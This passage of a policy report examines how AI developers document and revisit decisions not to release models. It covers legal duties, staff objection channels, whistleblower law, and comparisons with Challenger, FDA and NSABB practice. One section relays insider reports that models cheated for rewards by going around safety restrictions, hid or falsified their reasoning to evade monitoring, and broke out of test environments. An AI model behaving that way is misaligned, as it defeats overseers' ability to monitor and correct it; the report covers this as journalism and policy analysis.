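| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

None of these steps involves recording or publishing individual decisions, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. But auditors generally need documents, so if they ask how a company decided which models to release, its staff will have a practical reason to record decisions not to release too. Whether auditors ask depends largely on what the companies hire them to examine.

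A separate federal scheme could also create records of unreleased models. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had signed an executive order allowing the government to examine the security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. Participation is voluntary. If a developer submits a model and then decides not to release it, the government may hold test results and correspondence that the public never sees.

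### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI also has some obligations that its competitors do not. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), which a nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after obtaining 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

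The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release. OpenAI is unusual in having an identifiable body outside its management that can refuse a launch.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said its requests for more information had held up releases many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models these were, what worried the committee or what satisfied it. These may be among the best-documented refusals at any AI company, but outsiders know of them only because Kolter answered questions in court.

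OpenAI must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and the first was due soon as of September 2026. Not For Private Gain urged the company to use the report to disclose when and how the committee had delayed or stopped releases. The attorneys general had asked for an account of progress, which OpenAI could probably give without discussing any particular model. The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time, so it is unclear who keeps its files.

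### Filings for investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material factors that make those shares a risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and the size of its likely effect, so a fairly unlikely event can be material if the effect would be very large.

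This probably explains why Anthropic used an amended prospectus in November 2026 to disclose that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That judgement was mostly a forecast, but people deciding whether to buy a company's shares would want to know that it expects AI to double the pace of its research. Investors can also sue if a prospectus omits something important that it should have included.

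Public filings are preserved more reliably than most companies' safety pages. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, posts the filings online with their dates, and an amendment does not replace the document it amends. Anyone can compare the two, so a deletion like the one Anthropic made in November remains visible.

Securities filings are a limited record of decisions not to release, because the test for disclosure is whether investors would care, which has little to do with whether the safety reasoning was sound. A company would probably have to disclose that it was holding back the product on which next year's revenue depended, but it could leave out a small voice-copying tool, however dangerous. Even when it had to disclose a decision, it might describe the lost sales and say little about the tests that led to the decision.

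Companies also tend to describe risks in general terms, for example by warning that they may delay or withhold models. US courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has. A listed developer that has withheld an important model should therefore be careful about describing withholding as only a possibility.

### Lawsuits and legal privilege

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant documents once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting certain emails, messages and drafts. The other side can then demand relevant material in a process called discovery. Courts can punish a company that loses electronic records it should have kept. If the company destroyed them on purpose, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to it.

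Much of the reasoning behind a decision not to release a model may be in informal messages, like those in the Slack channel where OpenAI's staff discussed the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Such messages are easy to lose. In 2023, a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic. Google's system deleted the chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them.

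A litigation hold preserves existing records relevant to a dispute but doesn't require anyone to create new ones. It also comes too late if nobody expects a lawsuit until years after the decision. That is likely when a developer decides not to release a product, since people seldom sue over harm from a product that never reached them. Documents produced in discovery often stay confidential between the parties unless someone uses them in court.

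A company can also withhold from the other side documents covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. If a safety researcher writes to OpenAI's or Google's lawyers to ask whether releasing a model would make the company liable for fraud, the company can probably keep that message secret. It cannot make the model's test results secret by attaching them to the message, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion does not make the discussion privileged either.

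A candid memo explaining why a company withheld a model can become a legal liability if the company later releases the model. If staff wrote that the model would help criminals, and the company released it a year later, a victim's lawyers would want that memo more than almost any other document. Executives may therefore write less, or put the whole discussion through the legal department. The company can still read its own privileged files, but lawyers tend to restrict who sees them because sharing them widely can forfeit the privilege. A product manager who reopens the question three years later may not be allowed to read the original reasons, or may not know that they exist.

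The same memo can also protect the company. If it shows that staff identified a danger, and a later document shows how they dealt with it, the company has evidence that it acted with reasonable care. The company is probably in the worst position if it documented a warning well and then released the model without explaining why.

### A worked case

Suppose that in February 2027 a large Californian developer finishes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its staff, some of them in New York, begin using it to write software. Testers find that it would help criminals break into company networks, and the chief executive decides not to release it. No one outside the company has access. The company has signed the EU Code and the White House Accord, sells other models in Europe, and is listed on an American stock exchange.

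| Source of the duty | What the company must do | Must it record why it refused? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Notify the Commission of the model, assess its risks during development and keep track of key decisions; no Model Report | Probably, but in no set form and for no stated period |
| California | Follow its published framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; no transparency report | No |
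| New York | Much the same as in California, plus a current disclosure statement | No |
| White House Accord | Nothing legally binding, though an auditor or board committee may ask about the decision | No |
| Securities law | Tell investors if the refusal is material to them | Only as far as investors need to know |
| Lawsuits | Preserve relevant documents if it reasonably expects a suit | No, but it must not destroy a relevant record that exists |

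If the company were OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would also oversee the decision. For any other developer, the EU's rule on key decisions is the only one in the table that comes close to requiring a record of the decision, and it is uncertain how far it applies to a model that only staff use. The summaries for California and New York would cover what could go wrong when employees use the model, but the company refused to release it because of what criminals might do with it.

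The company would have to document much more if, instead of withholding the model from all outsiders, it gave the model to ten firms to help them secure their networks. California and New York would probably treat this as deployment, so the company would have to publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. If some of the firms were in Europe, it might also need a full Model Report.

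If the company put the model on general sale in 2028, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risks were acceptable and how it had decided to proceed. None of these rules expressly requires the company to mention that it had refused to release the model a year earlier, though a careful official might ask whether it had ever decided otherwise.

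## What happens to objections from staff?

Employees are often the first to notice that a company is about to release something it once held back, or to skip a review that might have stopped a release. Company rules and laws rarely require a record of a decision not to release, so much can depend on a colleague who remembers the reasons and is willing to repeat them. That colleague needs to be able to object without losing their job, and to get an answer.

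### Disputes over OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

By late 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models and features before release. People at OpenAI later disagreed about whether several releases had gone through it.

Former directors described the first dispute to journalists. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the panel had approved several contested additions to GPT-4. One of them, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved all of the additions.

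Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Former directors have said they heard about this from an employee, not from Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the episode as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

The evidence is stronger for a dispute about a later model, because it includes sworn testimony. In May 2026, jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Tasha McCauley, another former director, made the same complaint in her own deposition and identified the model as GPT-4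 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and made sure the panel reviewed the model anyway, according to a summary by the website AI Directory.

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. He put this to an expert witness as an assumption, and it conflicts with Murati's account, which is better evidence.

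All of this testimony calls for caution, because it came out in a lawsuit brought by the owner of a competitor and several witnesses had fallen out with Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The company announced in March 2024 that the firm had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The old board had publicly explained the dismissal by saying that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it.

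These accounts can all be true, because the disputes were mainly about whether Altman had been honest about the review, and an unreviewed model isn't necessarily dangerous. Toner and Murati each had something they could check, Toner by asking for a document and Murati by asking a lawyer, so neither had to win an argument about how risky the model was. The directors couldn't check anything in the Indian case, because nobody told them about it in time.

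Altman returned to his job within days of his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board. After Murati left in 2024, three of the people best placed to remember these disputes were no longer at the company.

### The departures of 2024

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Few of his colleagues could have left and said the same without risking money. OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

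Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign the agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The news site Vox obtained copies of the agreements, so there is documentary evidence. After the coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

Such a promise matters for decisions not to release because former employees may be the only people who remember the original reasons. If the company later reverses the decision and ignores those reasons, someone who signed the promise cannot say so publicly.

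In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish employees who go public after other routes have failed

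The signatories also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct. OpenAI answered that it agreed on the need for "rigorous debate" and already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman was a member of that committee until September, so an employee who objected to his decision before then would have been appealing partly to him.

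A separate group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Their letter proves only that they made these allegations.

### The executive who opposed adult mode

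In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned adult mode and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She denies this. The public has a newspaper report and both sides' accounts, but no document or sworn testimony to settle the matter.

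Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions. Koch, a co-author, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people like the former employee, so the paper is not neutral. But its point holds even if OpenAI's account is correct, because coworkers who can't tell why she lost her job may decide that objecting is too risky.

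OpenAI shelved adult mode two months later, after she had left, reportedly in part because other employees and advisers also opposed it. If OpenAI revives the plan, she will not be there to repeat her objections, and outsiders don't know whether anyone kept a record of them.

### Public dissent at Anthropic

Until 2026 most public resignations over safety were from OpenAI. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build the technology first because they trusted no rival to be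 as responsible.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately commented. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", a suspicion sceptics often raise when AI companies talk about the dangers of their own products.

Two senior colleagues agreed with much of what he had written and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were. Marks said the decision to keep building was due to commercial pressure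 and fear of less careful competitors.

All of these are signed public statements, so they are better evidence of what their authors believe than a quotation from an unnamed source. Hubinger was still at Anthropic in late November, so senior staff can evidently criticise its direction in public and stay. But his views were close to those of his chief executive, who had argued in September that the industry should slow down. These cases don't show whether a junior employee could publicly oppose a particular launch, which would be a harder test.

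None of the three identified a release that Anthropic should have refused or a refusal that it had wrongly reversed. Nor did a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading developers called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Statements like these can change a company's general policy, but they would be of little use to someone trying to find out two years later why the company had not released a particular model.

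### The Axios report

The warnings became more specific in November, though they were anonymous. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had given a similar account of researchers' concern after models broke out of their test environments, based on one unnamed source.

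Mills's sources said that models trained by trial and error were getting better at earning their rewards by cheating, including by going around safety restrictions. They said the most advanced of these models also showed less of their reasoning, or wrote out a misleading version of it, which made them harder to monitor. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several people feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

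OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay came before the story was published, so the story can't have caused it, though the internal arguments it describes may have contributed.

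More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company disputed the main point in its reply. But the story can't show how common the view is, because the companies employ thousands of people and worried employees have more reason to contact a reporter. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of them. Either company could find out fairly cheaply with an anonymous survey.

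### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

Employees who don't want to resign or talk to a reporter can use a formal channel. OpenAI has the most detailed public policy of any leading developer, and it covers contractors as well as employees. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, distinguishes misconduct, such as breaking a law or company rule, from an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak protections against known misuse and gaps in the launch process, so an employee can use the policy to object to a release that is legal.

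OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently. When someone reports misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, appoints an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally gives an update within 30 days. About a month after closing some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check whether the person who made the report has suffered for speaking up.

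At OpenAI, safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which consults subject experts. The team tries to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the matter is a "business or policy decision" in which the appropriate people have taken part, and take no further action. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell people who report anonymously when the review has ended, but doesn't promise them a written answer to their argument.

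This would have helped in the Deployment Safety Board disputes, which were about whether the right panel had reviewed a model. It would help much less when the right executives had all the facts and still made a bad decision. The people who decided to launch the flattering GPT-4o update had already heard from testers who thought it felt slightly off, so a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with the process.

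In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed OpenAI's expanded policy, which had grown from 3 pages to 13 and significantly or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no way to appeal and no published figures on how well the system works, and it doubted that the promise not to retaliate had legal force. One useful figure would be the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) consider this more informative than the number of releases a company stopped.

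OpenAI also lists leaks to the media as a form of misconduct. Its staff may go to regulators, legislators and law enforcement without telling the company, but those who spoke to Mills could have been risking their jobs.

### Anthropic's policy on noncompliance

Anthropic's published channel is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI noted that Anthropic did not present the December 2025 version as a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies that were not public at the time. Employees, directors and, apparently, research partners can use the channel, and they can report anonymously through an outside company's software.

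In that version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps decide on release plans, so an employee could have been complaining to the person whose decision they disputed. Anthropic released an update internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Anthropic said the update added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy. The informal route is sensible, since an employee may be unsure what the policy requires and unwilling to accuse anyone.

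A channel for reporting broken rules doesn't cover objections to decisions the rules allow. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. If an employee had thought in June that Fable 5's safeguards were still too weak against hackers, releasing the model would probably not have counted as noncompliance. The employee could have argued with their managers, but the formal protection was for reports of noncompliance.

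Other developers have disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI reported having an unpublished whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their policies.

### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives some of these promises legal force by forbidding developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

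Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees. The company must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. It must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except where a disclosure accuses one of them. Few other legal rules would put an employee's objection and the company's answer in front of the board, but the law sets no minimum time for keeping either.

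If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. This demanding standard could affect the outcome of a case like that of the dismissed OpenAI executive, if the law protected the report.

Many staff reports fall outside SB 53's whistleblower protections. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The definition also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs. The law is vague about which employees it covers. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of a safety team.

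Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's AI law before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, so the law doesn't protect some of the people most likely to find a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The fine for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

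An older California law protects all employees who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager. SB 53 expanded what they can report by placing new legal duties on AI developers. Any employee now has legal protection for reporting that a company has published a misleading account of catastrophic risk or ignored its own published safety framework. Federal protection specifically for AI workers was still a proposal in August 2026.

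### A lawful but unwise release

Suppose a developer in California has withheld a voice-copying tool because criminals could use it to impersonate people. A rival launches a similar tool, and the developer's product team now wants to release the withheld one without any new protections. No law forbids the release, but a tester remembers the original decision and objects.

| Where the tester could take the objection | What would probably happen |
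|---|---|
| A channel like OpenAI's | Staff review the concern, but may close it as a business decision that the right people made |
| A channel like Anthropic's | It does not cover the objection, because impersonation is outside the frontier safety policy |
| SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger | It does not apply, because the harm comes from many small frauds that people direct |
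| California's protection for reports of illegal conduct | It applies only if the company has also broken a law, for example by misleading the public |
| A newspaper | The story may stop the release, but the company may dismiss the tester for leaking |

In none of these cases does the company have to explain in writing why the earlier reasons no longer apply. The tester may be wrong, and a company can't let every employee veto a product, but a written explanation would burden it far less than a veto. One American regulator has required something close to this for decades.

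### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion" when their professional judgement on a technical, legal or policy decision differs from the agency's established position. They do not have to allege misconduct, so the programme covers the lawful but unwise decisions that AI developers' channels handle badly.

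Staff are expected to try to settle the disagreement informally first. If that fails, the process has these steps:

1. The employee files a written statement that sets out the agency's position, their own view, and what could happen if the agency does not adopt it.
2. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies. Personal grievances and allegations of wrongdoing go elsewhere.
3. A panel set up for the case examines the disagreement and writes a report. The employee can nominate candidates for one of its seats.
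4. A senior manager considers the report and sends the employee a written decision with reasons.
5. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior staff official, who also answers in writing.

The NRC publishes a short summary of the outcome. If the employee wants the full case file made public, the agency first reviews it and removes sensitive material. The programme doesn't reconsider an issue it has already settled unless there is significant new information. This rule stops an objector from raising the same issue repeatedly until someone gives in. An AI company could apply the same rule to product teams that keep asking to release something.

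Michael Peck's case at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how an objection can stay on record after it is rejected. Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2013 he filed an opinion arguing that, given what geologists had learned about nearby faults, the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that it met the earthquake requirements of its licence. The NRC rejected the opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running. In 2014, after the Associated Press had reported on the dispute, the agency published the file. Anyone reconsidering the question can read both Peck's argument and the agency's answer. Outsiders have much less to go on for any of the disputes at OpenAI.

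The NRC's programme has not removed the fear of retaliation. In a 2018 NRC study of reprisal, some employees who had formally disagreed reported harm to their careers, and others were reluctant to speak up. These self-reports can't prove that a disagreement caused a poor appraisal, but a programme depends on whether employees believe it is safe to use. An AI company could publish less than the NRC does, because its files contain trade secrets and details that could help attackers. It could still give the objector a written answer and a right of appeal, since neither requires publishing anything.

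## How do other fields record a refusal and reconsider it?

The NRC keeps an employee's objection on file after rejecting it. An AI developer that withholds a model has a slightly different problem, because its refusal must stay in force while people decide whether to overturn it. Space engineers, drug regulators, flu researchers and programmers have all faced this problem, and the space engineers' failure is the best documented.

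### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against the launch the night before and then changed its mind.

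Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers later found soot where hot gas had got past a seal. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of them, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

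On a conference call with NASA, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. This was a good refusal, with a reason and a condition that anyone could check, and Thiokol had put it in writing.

The NASA managers responsible for the boosters objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes.

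In the private discussion, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. they told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

The managers had some evidence on their side. In tests, O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the danger. But none of this showed that a real joint would seal at 26°F. No one presented the full record of earlier flights that night, but it would have supported the engineers. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

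The biggest change during the evening was in the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, so the managers approved the launch. Boisjoly described the same shift. The Commission left it out of its formal findings and concluded there that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Still, the testimony is persuasive because it comes from both Lund, who changed his position, and Boisjoly, who didn't.

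Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing. Thiokol sent a one-page fax with the case for launching, but did not mention that it had recommended the opposite earlier that evening or that some of its engineers still objected. Mulloy and his superior decided the matter did not need to go higher, so the launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers approved the launch without knowing about the dispute.

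NASA had also recorded an earlier refusal in July 1985, when it placed a formal restriction on further launches after a seal failed on a previous flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the same senior officials knew about neither the restriction nor the waivers. The Commission found that no system required all levels of management to consider them.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Hardy's remark on the call is better evidence of this, because he made it before the launch, while the Commission was judging after the disaster. An AI company could therefore require whoever gives final approval to see both the original recommendation against release and the later one in favour. When Google's leaders approved Bard, they may not have seen the reviewers' recommendation to block it, which the head of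 the review team had reportedly removed.

AI developers can't copy the engineers' condition as easily. NASA could have met it by waiting for a warmer day, but a withheld model does not get safer with time, so someone has to build a safeguard or find new evidence.

### What the FDA puts in a refusal

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the agency decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012) requires the FDA to describe the specific deficiencies it found. When it can, the agency also recommends how to fix them. Most letters concern safety, effectiveness or manufacturing.

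Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the company can then resubmit the application, withdraw it, or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse it. Withdrawing does not count against a later application. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

A company that resubmits has to address every deficiency in the letter. Suppose the FDA lists three: the trial was too small to show that the drug works, several patients had unexplained liver damage, and the factory failed an inspection. The company might answer with a larger trial, an analysis of the liver cases and a repaired factory. News that a rival had started selling a similar drug would not count, because it addresses none of the three. Reviewers new to the application can check each answer against the list.

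Companies can also argue that the FDA is wrong. Under the current rules, eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the agency offers a meeting after each letter to discuss what the company must do next. A company that disagrees about the science can take the dispute to increasingly senior officials and suggest that the FDA consult outside experts.

An AI company could list its reasons for withholding a model in the same way, so that anyone who later proposes releasing it has to answer each one. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA writes the letter to a different organisation, which has to satisfy it, while an AI company would be writing to itself and could decide that a deficiency no longer mattered.

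### What drug companies told the public

Until 2025, the FDA generally kept its letters refusing drug approval confidential unless it later approved the drug. So the public usually learned about a refusal from the company that received it, much as outsiders now learn about an AI developer's decision not to release a model from the developer itself.

In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the agency's refusal letters with what the companies had announced. The letters contained 687 reasons for refusal, and only 93 of them, or about 14%, appeared in the press releases, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. This figure may make companies look worse than they were, because press releases are short and investors may not need to hear about every flaw in a factory. But when the FDA had asked for a new clinical trial for safety or effectiveness, companies failed to mention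 it about 40% of the time, according to the FDA. That omission is harder to excuse, because a new trial can delay a drug by years.

The FDA began publishing the letters in July 2025, but its policy has been unsteady since then:

| Date | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved |
| September 2025 | Published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release new letters promptly |
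| April 2026 | Paused publication after an unnamed drug company filed a petition |
| July 2026 | Confirmed the pause, then published 14 more letters within days |
| October 2026 | Restated its commitment to openness about its scientific reasons |
| November 2026 | Appeared to have paused publication again |

The first batch added little because, as *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out, most of the letters were already public. The September batch mattered more because it gave the public its first access to letters about drugs that the FDA had not later approved.

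Publication seems to have made companies more candid. Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* said that companies had become more forthcoming about refusals, which is plausible, though it is an impression and not a count like the one from 2015. The law firm Debevoise warned clients in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors and regulators could now check a company's statements against the letter.

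The objections are partly legal and partly practical. Jungman argued in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* (2025) that the FDA's own regulations forbid it to disclose an application's existence before approving it. In July 2026 the government planned to propose a rule that would allow publication, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, said the agency had not published the letters in his time because it lacked the staff to remove confidential material from them.

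The FDA documents its refusals of drugs much better than its changes of mind about publishing those refusals. It stopped publishing them in April without a public announcement and confirmed the pause only in July, to the trade publication Fierce Biotech. In November, a journalist again had to work out what had happened (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

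### Refusals and withdrawals in Europe

In the European Union, a 2004 regulation requires the European Medicines Agency to publish every refusal under the central approval procedure, with the reasons, after removing commercially confidential information. Publication therefore does not depend on who runs the agency, whereas in the United States it seems to.

The regulation also requires companies to explain why if they withdraw an application before the agency's scientific committee has given an opinion. The agency publishes that explanation, along with its own assessment if it has written one, so a company can't hide an unfavourable review by withdrawing just before the vote. AI developers have no such rule for releases that staff quietly drop before anyone formally refuses them.

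A company that disagrees with a negative opinion has 15 days to ask the committee to re-examine it. The committee then appoints different lead assessors, who may consider only the points the company has raised and the scientific data available the first time. If the company has new data, it has to apply again. The procedure therefore separates the argument that the first judgement was wrong from the argument that something has changed since. AI developers tend to combine the two when they reverse a refusal.

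### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, two research teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each found mutations that let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The work showed that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic, but someone might also have learned from the papers how to start one.

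The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions but leaving out details that would let others repeat the work. Its members judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits, according to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), a journal article on the decision.

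The board reopened the question less than four months later. In February the authors had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and cleared up some misunderstandings. They then revised their papers. The WHO advised full publication. On 29 and 30 March the board's members read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

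The board's first public statement mentioned new evidence but did not elaborate on it, CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. Its fuller report, the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), set out the arguments on both sides:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the Fouchier paper? | No. The mutated virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes. It appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the natural strain |
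| Would the details help public health? | Yes. They could improve monitoring and vaccine planning | Perhaps, but not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and the details could distract from more important mutations |
| What about other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to come quickly |

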